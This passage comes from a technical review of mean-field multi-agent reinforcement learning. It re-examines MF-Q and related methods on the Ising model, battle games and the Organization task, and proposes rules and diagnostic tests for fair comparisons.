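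The magnet's correct behavior is known, so the trained agents can be checked against it. Yang and colleagues simulated the same magnet with a Monte Carlo method that physicists use, which flips random spins and keeps or rejects each flip according to how much it changes the energy. They compared how ordered the two grids became, measured as the difference between the numbers of up and down spins divided by the total. At a temperature of 0.9 the spins stayed aligned. At about 1.2, the critical temperature, patches formed and the order began to break down, and at higher temperatures the spins pointed at random. MF-Q produced nearly the same curve as the simulation, and Yang and colleagues present it as the first solution of the Ising model by reinforcement learning without a model of the environment.

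As in the small grid game, the reward is linear in the share x of neighbours pointing up:

$$r_j=2\lambda\,a_j\,(2x-1)$$

An agent that knows x knows its reward for either action exactly, so this task couldn't have exposed lost information either.

The match with the simulation is also less surprising than it looks, because agents that have learned their values are themselves simulating the magnet. With λ = 1, pointing up is worth S/2 and pointing down −S/2, where S is the sum of the neighbours' spins. An agent with correct values and a Boltzmann policy at temperature τ therefore points up with probability 1/(1 + exp(−S/τ)). Physicists simulate magnets with this same rule, which they call the heat-bath method. On an infinite grid it has a critical temperature of 1/ln(1 + √2), about 1.13. The code that Yang and colleagues published learns the values with a table, so the experiment is a good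 check for bugs in the program.

The comparison does test the choice of neighbourhood. If every agent had responded to the average of the whole grid, order would have survived up to a temperature of 2, by the calculation in the previous section, and the curve would have been badly wrong. He et al. object that the 2018 experiments used either a single neighbourhood or several that were almost isolated from each other. That is true of the Gaussian Squeeze, where all agents are neighbours, but not of the grid, where each spin shares neighbours with eight others.

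### The battle game

The third task is a fight between two armies of 64 agents on a 40 by 40 grid in MAgent, a simulator for large groups. An agent earns 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for hitting one. It loses 0.005 for every move, 0.1 for attacking an empty cell, and 0.1 when an enemy attacks or kills it. Yang and colleagues trained each method for 2,000 rounds of self-play, in which an army fights another army trained by the same method. They then ran 2,000 rounds of battles between armies trained by different methods.

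MF-Q outperformed independent Q-learning, and both outperformed MF-AC. Yang and colleagues found the same ranking with 8, 144 and 256 agents. They suggest that the Q-learning methods benefited from replaying old experience in random order, which stabilizes learning, and perhaps from Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values.

Two thousand battles are enough to estimate a win rate to within about two percentage points, but only for the particular armies that fought. A second training run with different random numbers could have produced a much weaker MF-Q army, and more battles between the first two armies would not have shown this. Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs for this task.

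The battle game could have revealed a loss from averaging, because it matters a great deal which teammate is attacking and where. But MF-Q's opponents, independent Q-learning and an ordinary actor-critic, receive no information about other agents' actions. MF-Q's win therefore shows that the average action is more useful than no information about those actions. Measuring what averaging loses would require an opponent that receives the other agents' individual actions.

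*Pytorch Version for Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by the programmer deligentfool, is a rewrite of the 2018 program. In this version, the mean action is averaged over the agent's entire team, including the agent itself, so all 64 agents receive the same mean action and can't tell from it what anyone nearby is doing. The independent Q-learning baseline shares one network across the team, as MF-Q does, and differs only in lacking the mean action, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the mean action.

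Other details in the same code are worrying. The lines that draw an action from the Boltzmann distribution are switched off, so the agents always take the action with the highest estimated value. The temperature still falls during training, as it should, but has no effect. The instructions recommend switching the lines back on if training sometimes fails to converge. The program also stores each reward with the previous step's mean action, whereas the published algorithm uses the new one. A battle that ends with equal kills counts as a win for both sides, so the two win rates can add up to more than 100%. Anyone who runs this code unchanged as "MF-Q" is testing a noticeably different algorithm from the one in the paper.

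### The 2025 retest

Zheng and colleagues compared the same four kinds of method with their own grouping method on the battle game. They trained with 128 agents, 64 on each side, then tested the trained agents in larger battles without further training. The table gives the mean and spread of the rewards over three random seeds.

| Agents | Plain Q-learning | MF-Q | Actor-critic | MF-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
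| 128 | 187 ± 66 | 174 ± 71 | 306 ± 23 | 318 ± 29 |
| 288 | 138 ± 306 | 92 ± 108 | 566 ± 182 | 551 ± 68 |
| 512 | 428 ± 542 | 176 ± 218 | 964 ± 373 | 1,019 ± 145 |

MF-Q has a lower mean than plain Q-learning in every row, but the spreads are too large to conclude that this reverses the 2018 result. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap of 13 at 128 agents has a standard error of about 56, and the gap of 252 at 512 agents has a standard error of about 340. The results are consistent with MF-Q being either somewhat better or somewhat worse than Q-learning.

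The actor-critic method MF-AC beat MF-Q by 459 (standard error 74) at 288 agents and by 843 (standard error 151) at 512 agents. These gaps are large enough to take seriously even with only three seeds, and they contradict the 2018 ranking, in which both Q-learning methods beat both actor-critic methods.

Both studies ran the same algorithms, so the cause is probably the settings, the length of training or the opponent. Zheng and colleagues don't name the opponent they used for these scores.

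Comparing each method in the retest with its mean-field version gives a direct measure of what the mean action adds. For the actor-critics, the mean action changed the reward by +12, −15 and +55 in the three rows, all well within the noise. The spread of MF-AC was less than half that of the ordinary actor-critic at the two larger sizes. This might mean the mean action makes training more reliable, but with three seeds a difference in spread that large occurs by chance about a quarter of the time.

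Rewards rise with group size because there are more enemies to kill, so dividing by the number of enemies makes the sizes easier to compare. MF-Q earned 2.7 per enemy at 128 agents, 0.6 at 288 and 0.7 at 512. At the same sizes, plain Q-learning earned 2.9, 1.0 and 1.7, and MF-AC earned 5.0, 3.8 and 4.0. A kill is worth 5, so MF-AC was close to wiping out the other side at the size it trained on, and it kept most of that ability in larger battles. MF-Q and plain Q-learning lost much of theirs. Plain Q-learning has no mean action, so averaging can't fully explain the drop.

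### Other comparisons with MF-Q

MF-Q beat plain Q-learning most clearly in *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where 20 agents fought 12 stronger enemies. The enemies all followed the same policy, set in advance, and the simulator replaced the dead to keep the numbers constant. After three training runs per method and 30 test games, the average reward was 0.70 for MF-Q and −0.03 for Q-learning. The MF-Q agents killed 193 enemies and lost 92 agents. The Q-learning agents ended up cornered and killed almost no enemies.

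In the paper's proposed method, agents exchange information with their neighbours and learn how much weight to give each one. This method scored 0.91. The researchers attribute MF-Q's lower score to information lost in the mean action, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because agents in the proposed method also received information about what their neighbours could see. A version that took a plain average of the same information scored 0.50, below MF-Q, so receiving more information doesn't necessarily help agents do better.

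The same paper compares learned policies with a fixed rule. Data packets travel through a network of 20 routers, and each packet is an agent that chooses its next link. Under the fixed rule, a packet takes the shortest path and waits whenever a link is full. The learned policies were trained with 20 packets and then tested with 40 and 60 without retraining. The table gives the average delivery time in steps.

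| Packets | Shortest path with waiting | Plain Q-learning | MF-Q | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.7 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 13.7 | 83.6 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| 60 | 14.7 | 132.0 | 15.5 | 12.6 |

Against Q-learning alone, MF-Q looks superb. Against a rule that anyone could write in an afternoon, it wins at one size out of three.

In the battle game with 64 agents a side, Ma and colleagues found that MF-Q beat independent Q-learning but lost to two methods that weight the neighbours unequally. They then tested the trained agents in larger armies, against MF-Q agents trained at the larger size. MF-Q transferred worst. Their own weighted method won nearly every battle against MF-Q trained at 100 a side, and 32% against MF-Q trained at 400. Random weights did worse than the plain average, so making the weights unequal is not enough to improve results.

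Whether MF-Q is better than MF-AC seems to depend on the study. Yang, Liu and Zhou added food to the battle game as a second source of reward, and MF-Q lost to every other method they tried, including MF-AC, over 1,000 battles. This matches the 2025 retest but not the 2018 results.

Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, scaled all three of the 2018 tasks to 1,000 agents and beyond, with five seeds and a significance test. Their agents learned offline, from recordings of earlier games instead of by playing. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play, an offline version of MF-Q trained on expert recordings scored 94.3 on the Ising model, 78.4 on the Gaussian Squeeze and 72.3 in battle. The researchers' own method scored slightly lower on the Ising model, at 93.5. But MF-Q had played the recorded games, which gave an MF-Q learner an advantage in copying them. When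 a different method produced the recordings, the researchers' method scored 4.1 points higher than MF-Q. The Gaussian Squeeze had also changed, with continuous actions and 50 steps per game, so its scores can't be compared with those from 2018.

### Rules for a fair test

The baseline should differ from MF-Q only in the mean action. It should have the same network, observations, exploration schedule, embedding and replay buffer, and be tuned with the same effort. The easiest way to do this is to run the MF-Q program with zeros in place of the mean action. A rule that doesn't learn, such as "everyone picks 1" or "take the shortest path", is also worth adding to find out whether the task was hard.

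A comparison of methods should repeat the training, not just the testing. In the 2025 retest, the Q-learning scores at 128 agents had a spread of about 70 between seeds. With three seeds per method, a standard significance test would reliably detect only a gap of more than 200, which is larger than the scores themselves. Detecting a gap of 50 would take about 30 seeds per method. Few people can train that many with hundreds of agents, but showing the result of every run requires no extra training and lets readers see whether one lucky seed produced the average.

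Test opponents need as much care as random seeds. An army trained by self-play has only fought armies like itself, and its total reward in a test depends on its opponent. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for competing teams, uses hand-written opponents as a fixed comparison. After 40 million game steps, all the learned methods were still losing to these opponents on points, and they first won half their games only after 51 to 166 million steps. Matches among the learned methods alone would have ranked them at 40 million steps without showing that they were all poor. By the end of training, all six learned methods ranked above all three hand-written ones in a tournament where every pair played 200 games. The winner, a form of independent learning with memory, was still improving after 250 million steps, so a shorter experiment might have ranked it lower.

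A tougher check is to freeze the trained agents and train a new opponent to beat them. Li, Wang and Jin measure exploitability in a similar way. They train three different learners against the frozen policy and keep the largest gain any of them achieves. True exploitability may be higher, since a better learner might find a weakness that all three missed.

The agents should be tested at group sizes they never trained on. The Gaussian Squeeze is a severe test only when the group size changes. Agents trained in a group of 500 should learn to average 0.89 each, for a total of 445. If 1,000 agents then behave the same way, the total is 890 and the reward falls from 423 to about 2. The agents cannot detect the change from the mean action, which is identical in both groups because it records the share of agents choosing each action, not the number. In the battle game, the map should grow with the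 armies to keep the crowding the same, and the agents should be compared with an army trained at the new size, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

Include a task whose reward depends on identity, or the comparison can't detect what averaging loses. Subramanian and colleagues have an example with one agent and four neighbours, described earlier. A small change to the Ising game gives a version for a whole group. Let each agent earn its reward for matching its left and right neighbours and for *differing* from the ones above and below:

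$$r=\tfrac12\,a\,(a_{\text{left}}+a_{\text{right}}-a_{\text{above}}-a_{\text{below}})$$

The best arrangement has rows that alternate between up and down, which gives every agent a reward of 2. For agents that see each neighbour separately, this game is exactly as hard as the original, because swapping the names "up" and "down" in every other row turns one into the other. Agents that see only the mean action cannot solve it, because a shared rule that counts how many neighbours point up treats all four directions alike. From a random start, these agents match their sideways neighbours as often on average as their vertical ones, so the two halves of the reward cancel to 0.

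Running both versions of the game separates two reasons a method might beat MF-Q, which the battle game does not. If a method beats MF-Q on the striped version but ties with it on the original, it is gaining from knowing which agent took which action. If it wins on both, it is probably just learning faster. The agents should share one network without an embedding in this test, because with an embedding each agent could memorise the right direction for its row and earn 2 without looking at its neighbours.

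## Finding out whether missing information is what holds the agents back

A group of agents may earn less than a better-informed rival because it lacks information about its neighbours, because it trained badly, or because it averages the wrong set of agents. In 2021, He and colleagues ran an experiment in which methods using a mean action earned as little as half the best possible reward. Their results suggest that the average left out agents who mattered, which is a narrower cause than the mean-field approximation they blamed.

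### The Organization task

The experiment uses a task from *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* (He, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020). The task models a business whose workers both cooperate and compete. At each step, every worker picks one of three actions. "Self" gives the worker a large reward and does nothing for the firm, "group" helps the firm but leaves the worker worse off, and "balance" benefits both a little. The firm's financial health has five levels. It drops a level when more workers choose self than group, rises a level when more choose group, and stays the same when the two are equal. If everyone chooses group, it rises two levels.

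A worker's reward is the sum of its own pay, a group reward that depends on everyone's actions, and a bonus equal to a fixed fraction of the firm's total reward at the previous step. Workers can't see the firm's health. They see only whether orders are meagre, several or many, and each other's actions, which they observe correctly 80% of the time.

The best policy depends on the number of orders. Everyone should choose group when there are few orders and self when there are many. In between, group choosers should outnumber self choosers by exactly one. A larger majority, short of everyone, has the same effect on the firm's health, so each extra group chooser gives up pay without helping the firm.

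The task is anonymous, so a worker in a firm of fixed size can work out the group reward from its own action and the mean action of all the others.

### Four workers in a diamond

To show what can go wrong, He and colleagues consider a single step of the four-worker firm mentioned earlier. The workers are arranged in a diamond and each is linked to its two neighbors, so worker 1 is linked to workers 2 and 4 but not to worker 3. They score the firm by adding up one term for each of the four links. Each term is the two workers' own pay plus a group reward, calculated as if those two were the whole firm. To find the joint action with the highest score, they eliminate one worker at a time. For every combination of actions by workers 1 and 3, they find worker 4's best action and record the score it achieves. They then drop worker 4 from the problem and do the same for workers 3 and 2. That leaves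 a score for each of worker 1's actions. They choose the action with the highest score, and from it they can read off everyone else's best action.

Two joint actions, (self, group, group, group) and (group, self, self, group), tie for the highest score, and both earn the firm 12. When He and colleagues put the group reward for all four workers into every term, the same procedure finds (self, balance, group, group), which earns 13. They also try a version in which each worker responds to the mean action of its two neighbours. The workers then alternate between self and group around the diamond and again earn the firm 12.

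Simple payoffs reproduce all of these totals. Every worker gets 2 if group choosers outnumber self choosers and 1 if there is a tie, while choosing self adds 4 and choosing balance adds 1. One self chooser and three group choosers then earn 4 × 2 + 4 = 12, two of each earn 4 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 12, and the best joint action earns 4 × 2 + 4 + 1 = 13. There must also be a penalty for a self majority, or four self choosers would earn 16. These payoffs are reconstructed from the published totals, not taken from the paper.

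They show why scoring in pairs misses the last point. If worker 2 switches to balance from (self, group, group, group), group choosers still outnumber self choosers two to one, so nobody loses anything and worker 2 gains 1. But scored as a firm of two, workers 1 and 2 go from a tie to a self majority, so the score for their link falls. Worker 2 can tell that the switch is safe only if it knows that workers 3 and 4 both chose group, and worker 4 isn't its neighbour.

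### Firms of 27 to 100 workers

He and colleagues then trained agents in larger firms, using two actor-critic methods. In IA2C, each worker has its own actor and critic and predicts the others' actions from imperfect observations. In MADDPG, an established method, the critic takes the other agents' actions as input. The researchers built two versions of each method, one whose critic received the mean action of the worker's neighbours and one whose critic received the count vector for the whole firm.

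They arranged the workers in five kinds of network. The network determines whose actions go into a worker's average but doesn't affect the rewards, so the best possible total is the same for all five. The versions with counts reached that total every time, 3,180 with 27 workers and 11,910 with 100. The table gives the totals for the versions with a mean action, which were the same for both methods.

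| Network | 27 workers | Share of best | 100 workers | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 3,180 | 100% | 11,910 | 100% |
| Lattice | 2,820 | 89% | 9,450 | 79% |
| Circle | 2,700 | 85% | 9,960 | 84% |
| Star | 1,740 | 55% | 6,120 | 51% |
| Tree | 1,620 | 51% | 6,000 | 50% |

He et al. attribute the poor results on star and tree graphs to the many two-agent neighbourhoods, which are hard to coordinate without knowing what happens outside them.

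The reconstructed payoffs reproduce the totals in the table when multiplied by 30, which may be the number of steps in an episode. With 27 workers, for example, 13 self choosers and 14 group choosers earn 27 × 2 + 13 × 4 = 106, and 30 times that is 3,180. The circle's totals fit a firm in which one worker in three chooses self, at every size that He and colleagues tried. On a circle, a worker and its two neighbours make a group of three, and the right mix for a firm of three is one self chooser and two group choosers. So the workers seem to have repeatedly found the right mix for a firm of three. With 100 workers, this gives 67 group choosers and 33 self choosers, when 50 and 49 would have been enough.

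On the tree, the totals match what the workers would earn if they all chose group or all chose balance. Other mixes of choices could produce some of the same totals, so this is only a likely account of what the agents learned.

### Why the averaged methods lost

One version of each method uses shares over the neighbours, and the other uses counts over the whole firm. The first row of the table separates these two differences. When everyone is linked, the critic still receives an average, but it covers the whole firm, and nothing is lost. The loss on the other networks therefore came from leaving workers out of the neighbourhood, not from averaging the ones inside it.

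He and colleagues didn't test the remaining combination, a count vector for the neighbours alone. It would be unlikely to help on the circle, where every worker has two neighbours and the count vector is twice the mean action. He, Doshi and Banerjee's *Robust Individualistic Learning in Many-Agent Systems* comes with code and specifications for a later version of the task, so the combination would be fairly easy to test.

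Their later paper, *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023), also fits this reading. It gives the critic a learned summary of the firm's hidden state and the other agents' mean action. They evidently considered an average workable when it covers the whole population.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about MF-Q because only the critics received the mean action, whereas an MF-Q agent also uses it to choose its own action. A worker at the edge of a star would still see only the central worker's action, so MF-Q would probably lose something there too, but the table doesn't show how much.

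The mean-action versions needed on average 43.35% fewer episodes to converge than the versions with counts. But that average includes all the networks on which they converged to a worse policy, and settling for an easier policy may take less time. The fully linked network would give a fair comparison because both versions reach the same result there, but He and colleagues don't give a separate percentage for it. They do report that it was among the slowest networks to train on.

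### Starting with a small copy

The experiment suggests an order in which to look for missing information in other tasks. Two parts of this procedure come from He and colleagues, who compared a partial average with a count of everyone and, in the 2020 paper, varied the noise. The rest is inferred from their results and the properties of averages, and isn't a published method.

The test can start with a copy of the task that has perhaps four to eight agents, few enough for the Q-function to take every other agent's action as a separate input. Eight agents with three actions each have 6,561 joint actions, which a simulator can run through in moments. One set of agents can train on the full joint actions and another on the mean action, with everything else the same. If the agents choose by responding to the previous step's actions, as in MF-Q, both sets should do so.

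If both sets do equally well, the agents don't need more information about actions, at least at this size. If both do badly, the problem is probably something else. In the 2020 experiments by He and colleagues, for example, the bonus in the Organization task depended on the previous step's reward, and agents that had neither that reward as an input nor any memory settled on a suboptimal policy. Those agents lacked information about the past, which no summary of their neighbours' current actions would have supplied.

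It also helps to know what a good score is. For a one-step game, the program can find the best score by trying every joint action. For longer tasks, the scores of fixed policies give a rough scale. In the two-worker Organization task, always choosing group scores 132, always choosing balance scores 198, and the best policy scores 226.9. An agent that scores 200 has learned little more than to choose balance.

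The small copy has to keep the feature that might cause the loss. With three workers on a circle, each worker's neighbourhood is the whole firm, so the loss disappears. The diamond leaves one worker out of each neighbourhood and loses 1 point in 13, or 8%. The circle of 100 loses 16%. A small gap on a small copy may therefore grow with size, so it's worth running two sizes, such as four and eight workers, to see whether the gap grows or shrinks.

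### The swap test

The next test needs only a simulator that can return to a saved state. It starts from a state in a training run and the joint action the agents chose there. For one agent, it swaps the actions of two neighbours that chose differently, which leaves the agent's mean action unchanged. It then runs the step from the saved state with the original and the swapped actions, using the same random numbers, and compares the agent's rewards.

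If an agent's reward changes when two of its neighbours swap actions, it matters which neighbour did what. In the striped version of the Ising game described in the previous section, suppose an agent points up, its left neighbour points up and the neighbour above points down. Those two neighbours contribute 1 to the agent's reward. If they swap directions, they contribute −1.

A second test, similar to the swap, checks whether the neighbourhood leaves out agents it should include. It keeps all the neighbours' actions fixed and changes the action of an agent outside the neighbourhood. In the diamond, if the workers start from the best joint action, (self, balance, group, group), and worker 3 switches to self, two workers choose self and only one chooses group. Everyone's group reward falls, but worker 1 still sees one neighbour choosing balance and one choosing group.

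| Change to the joint action | Original Ising game | Striped Ising game | Organization task on the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours trade actions | Same reward | Different reward | Same reward |
| An outsider changes its action | Same reward | Same reward | Different reward |

A different reward is a reason to change the method only if the agent's best action changes too, because otherwise the agent loses nothing. The earlier formula for the value of discarded information depends on the same condition. So the simulator should repeat each comparison for every action the agent could take. With five actions, 1,000 saved states and two simulated steps per comparison, that makes 10,000 steps for each kind of change, far fewer than a training run takes.

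The results are easier to trust if the test counts only swaps that the trained policies would produce with reasonable probability. Some swaps produce joint actions that would never happen, such as a goalkeeper and a striker trading places, and a loss in those cases doesn't matter in practice. The test also covers only a single step. If actions have delayed effects, the simulator has to keep running for a while after each version, with all the agents following their policies, and the results have to be averaged over enough runs to show a difference.

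### Widening, counting and identifying

The swap test suggests what information is missing, and retraining shows whether supplying it helps. The retrained versions should add information in order of how hard it is to supply, and each should keep everything the previous one had. If a version gains one kind of information but loses another, the two effects will be hard to tell apart.

One test is to widen the neighbourhood by keeping the average over nearby agents and adding an average over all agents. A single global average would be simpler, but it would lose the distinction between near and far. In the Organization task, widening closes the whole gap. The rewards there don't depend on the network, so the fully linked firm is the same problem as the tree, but with a wider average. Moving from the tree to the fully linked firm raises the total reward from 1,620 to 3,180 without adding any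 inputs to the critic.

How far to widen each agent's view depends on how influence spreads. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Decentralized Network Approach* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that move around a network of states, where each agent's reward and next state depend only on the share of agents in nearby states. It proves that the effect of distant states on the Q-function then decays exponentially with distance, so the error from ignoring them is controllable. Intuitively, if influence moves one link per step, something k links away can't affect an agent's reward for k steps, and the discount factor γ shrinks the effect at each step. At γ = 0.9, a guaranteed reduction to a tenth takes 22 links, though the effect usually fades much sooner. The Organization task has no such decay because every agent's action affects the reward immediately.

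One test is to give the network the number of neighbours along with their mean action. This would add nothing in a firm of fixed size, but He and colleagues later built an open version of the task, in which workers resign and a manager hires and fires. Suppose that 52% of the other workers choose group and 48% choose self. With 25 others, that is 13 against 12, and one more self chooser produces a tie, so the firm stops improving. With 75 others, it is 39 against 36, and one more self chooser still leaves a majority for group, so the firm keeps improving. A worker who sees only the percentages can't tell these situations apart.

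The last step adds identities by giving the network each neighbour's action as a separate input, always in the same order. If only this step closes the gap, the agents need to know who did what, as in the striped game. The full list will be too long to use with a large group, but it is needed only for diagnosis on the small copy.

The first version that matches the full joint action to within noise shows which information was missing. Sometimes each step closes part of the gap, which means that several kinds of information were missing.

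Each version needs enough training time. If the mean-action methods needed 43% fewer episodes, the methods with counts needed nearly 1.8 times as many, and a test that stops too early will make the richer input look useless. A second check is whether a gain comes from the information itself rather than from a larger network or a different random start. This can be tested by giving the network the same extra inputs taken from a random earlier step, which have the right format but describe the wrong moment. If the gain remains, it had little to do with what the neighbours were doing.

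### Ruling out other causes

A gap between the mean action and the full joint action can also come from the learning process, and the training loss won't show this. In the 2020 experiments by He and colleagues, the value losses fell to zero for every method, even for four independent learners that never found the best policy. The learners with a model of the others' actions found it within 20,000 to 30,000 episodes. When the firm was doing well, they split into two group choosers, one balance chooser and one self chooser, the same mix that earns 13 in the diamond.

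Besides plotting the shares of actions, as described earlier, one can check for oscillation by freezing every agent except one and retraining that one, once with the mean action and once with the full joint action. Because the others no longer change, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If it improves a lot with the mean action alone, the group hadn't settled, and the average may be fine. If it improves only with the full joint action, it was missing information.

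One way to test for weak exploration is to train the agents' networks first on examples of the best joint action, which is known on the small copy, and then let ordinary training continue. If agents that receive a mean action stay near the best outcome, their input can support it and the original run failed to find it. If they drift away while agents that receive full joint actions stay, missing information is the more likely cause. If both drift away, individual agents can probably get higher rewards by leaving, as they might in a firm where choosing self is well rewarded.

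A simulator can give the agents their neighbours' true actions instead of noisy ones. If the performance gap disappears, the noise caused it. He and colleagues tested the effect of noise by raising the chance of misreading another agent's action from 0 to 0.5 and counting how many of 10 runs found the best policy. Their method succeeded in every run up to a chance of 0.3, while MADDPG started to fail at around 0.1 and failed completely beyond 0.4. Counting successful runs suits this kind of test better than averaging rewards, because a method that finds the best policy in half its runs can have the same average reward as one that finds a mediocre policy every time.

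Even a perfect summary can't remove this kind of noise. Suppose workers misread 20% of actions, split evenly between the two wrong answers, in a firm of 100 where group choosers lead by one. On average the lead appears as 0.7, but random misreadings typically move it up or down by about 6. A worker couldn't see that lead in a single step, even with counts or identities. These agents need more accurate observations, or observations from several steps, before a richer summary of their neighbours is worth trying.

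## Keeping separate averages for different kinds of neighbours

Even when the swap test shows that it matters who did what, an agent may not need every neighbour's action. Often it only needs to know what its allies did and what its enemies did. Subramanian and colleagues built a version of MF-Q around this idea. Their multi-type method sorts the neighbours into M types, which are groups of agents that behave alike, and gives the Q-function one mean action per type:

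$$Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_1,\dots,\bar a_M)$$

Suppose an agent has two allies and two enemies. If the allies attack while the enemies retreat, the mean action of all four neighbours is half attack and half retreat. The mean is the same if the enemies attack while the allies retreat, although the agent should then run. With separate averages for allies and enemies, the agent can tell the two situations apart.

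The training loop barely changes. The program computes M averages instead of one, stores them, and feeds them to the network side by side. With five actions and four types, that makes 20 inputs instead of five. (When Subramanian and colleagues summarise MF-Q they repeat the stray minus sign in the Boltzmann policy, but the formula for their own method is correct.)

### One neighbour of each type

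MF-Q's derivation splits the Q-value into one term per neighbour. The multi-type derivation uses larger terms, each covering one neighbour of every type:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a)=\frac1X\sum_{g=1}^{X}Q_i(s,a_i,a_{g,1},\dots,a_{g,M})$$

Three allies and three enemies give X = 3 terms, each with one ally and one enemy. If the types have different numbers of agents, placeholder agents fill the gaps. The derivation uses these groups of agents, but the program never has to form them.

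The larger terms allow an ally's action to matter more or less depending on what an enemy does, which the pairwise factorisation rules out. But averaging is no longer automatically exact. With one neighbour per term, interpolating linearly between the pure actions removed the whole error, but that doesn't work when a term depends on two neighbours at once. Suppose each of two allies faces a different enemy, each enemy strikes high or low, and the agent's value is the share of strikes that its allies block by guarding at the right height. If one enemy strikes high and the other low, and one ally guards high and the other low, the allies block either both strikes or neither. Both type means are half high and half low either way, so the agent can't tell the two cases apart.

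### How much types reduce the error

Subramanian and colleagues measure the error of averaging by the average deviation, which is the average distance between a neighbour's one-hot action and the mean that replaces it. Suppose half the neighbours take action A and half take B. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and a neighbour that took A is at (1, 0), so its distance from the mean is √0.5, or about 0.71. The distance is the same for neighbours that took B. If all the A-takers are allies and all the B-takers are enemies, keeping a separate mean for each type reduces the deviation to 0, because each type's mean equals the action of every member.

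How much this helps depends on whether the types really behave differently.

| Allies taking A | Enemies taking A | Deviation from one mean | Deviation from two type means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In general, the bound on the deviation from a single mean combines the spread within each type with the distance from each type's mean to the overall mean. Keeping a separate average for each type removes that distance but leaves the spread.

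The printed bound on the error in the Q-value is then ½Lε, where ε is the average deviation and L is the smoothness constant, written M earlier. In the first row of the table, this gives 0.35L for one mean and 0 for two. The printed proof uses the length of the deviation where it should use the squared length. The bound still holds in this example, because the squared version gives a lower limit of 0.25L, but it can fail with more types. If three types each split evenly between two actions, the deviations of a whole term have a combined squared length of 1.5, so the error can reach 0.75L, while the printed bound is only 0.61L.

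The convergence theorem builds on this bound. It states that the learned values end up within a bounded distance of the Nash values:

$$Q_*-Q_t\le \tfrac12L\varepsilon-S$$

This inequality limits how far the learned values can fall below the Nash values but not how far they can rise above them. S depends on scaling constants from the proof that a user can't read directly from the game. If S is larger than ½Lε, the inequality would mean that the learned values always exceed the Nash values. The theorem also needs the same conditions as the 2018 theorem, and its proof uses the step that fails in the two-road game. If car and lorry drivers dislike the same crowded road, separate averages won't stop them from switching back and forth between roads together.

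### Whether more types can hurt

The user chooses the number of types. Subramanian and colleagues write that there is "no risk of overfitting when using more types", because adding types brings the approximation closer to the exact Q-function, up to the point where every agent is its own type. In their view, the only drawback is extra computation.

If the types have fixed sizes, splitting one in two doesn't reduce what the Q-function can represent, because the network can recompute the old average from the two new ones. But agents learn from limited experience, and splitting types greatly increases the number of situations they must learn about. The table shows this number for 20 neighbours with five actions each.

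| How the neighbours are divided | Network inputs | Possible combinations of mean actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 type of 20 | 5 | 10,626 |
| 2 types of 10 | 10 | about 1 million |
| 4 types of 5 | 20 | about 252 million |
| 10 types of 2 | 50 | about 577 billion |
| 20 types of 1 | 100 | about 95 trillion |

The last row is the full joint action, which averaging was supposed to avoid. A network doesn't need training data for every combination, but more inputs make it more likely to overfit to coincidences in the data. Averages for types with few neighbours also fluctuate more, as they do in the small neighbourhoods discussed earlier.

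Theory about mean-field games and mean-field control suggests the same. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, divide a population of differing players into groups and treat each group as an infinite crowd of identical players. Their bound on average exploitability is the sum of two errors, one from treating finite groups as infinite and one from ignoring differences within groups. As groups shrink, the first error grows and the second falls.

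They work this out for firms that make the same product but come in two kinds with different costs. Modelling the two kinds separately removes the error from differences, but raises the error from finite size by a factor of √α + √(1−α), where α is the share of firms of the first kind. For an even split, that is 41%. Two groups are certain to give the better bound once the number of firms exceeds

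$$N^*=\frac{C}{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(c_1-c_2)^2}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the two costs and C collects the other constants. If the cost difference halves, the threshold quadruples. If the split is 95 to 5 instead of even, the threshold is about five times as high. A small population of nearly similar firms may therefore be better off with one group.

Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for cooperating agents divided into classes. If rewards depend on the separate distribution within each class, the error grows as the sum of 1/√Nₖ over the classes, where Nₖ is the size of class k. For 100 agents, that sum is 0.1 with one class and 3.16 with ten classes of ten, 32 times as large. If rewards depend instead on the share of the whole population in each combination of class and action,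 splitting the 100 agents into ten classes makes the error only about three times as large, because small classes carry little weight.

These bounds don't apply directly to MF-Q, whose agents respond to the actual averages of their neighbours' actions. Still, the second form suggests a small change to the multi-type method. Instead of recording that half of an agent's allies attack, the input could record that a tenth of all its neighbours are allies who attack. The number of inputs stays the same, and the agent can also see whether its allies are outnumbered.

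### Battles between four teams

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on three games in the MAgent simulator. They trained each method for 2,000 games and repeated every experiment 50 times, far more than most studies in this field. They warn, however, that individual runs varied a lot.

The simplest game is a battle between four teams of 72 agents. The types are the teams, which every agent knows. Each team earns more for attacking some opponents than others, so group A gets 80 for killing a member of group B, 90 for one of C and 100 for one of D. The preferences run in a circle, so each team is another team's favourite target. In training, a team fought three copies of itself with slightly different rewards. Afterwards, four teams trained by different methods met in 1,000 face-offs of up to 500 steps, and the team with the most survivors won.

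The multi-type team won 60% of the games, whereas four equal teams would each win about 25%. It also learned faster and reached higher rewards in training. It did no better than the others for roughly the first 100 games because, according to Subramanian and colleagues, the teams had not yet developed different strategies.

Part of the 60% may come from how methods were assigned to groups. The multi-type method always played group A, whose favourite target, group D, used MF-AC, the weakest method in training. Plain MF-Q always played group C, whose favourite target used independent Q-learning. The plain average also mixed allies with enemies, so the result doesn't show whether the gain came from separating allies from enemies or from distinguishing the three enemy groups. Testing MF-Q with the teammates-only average described earlier would have helped to settle this.

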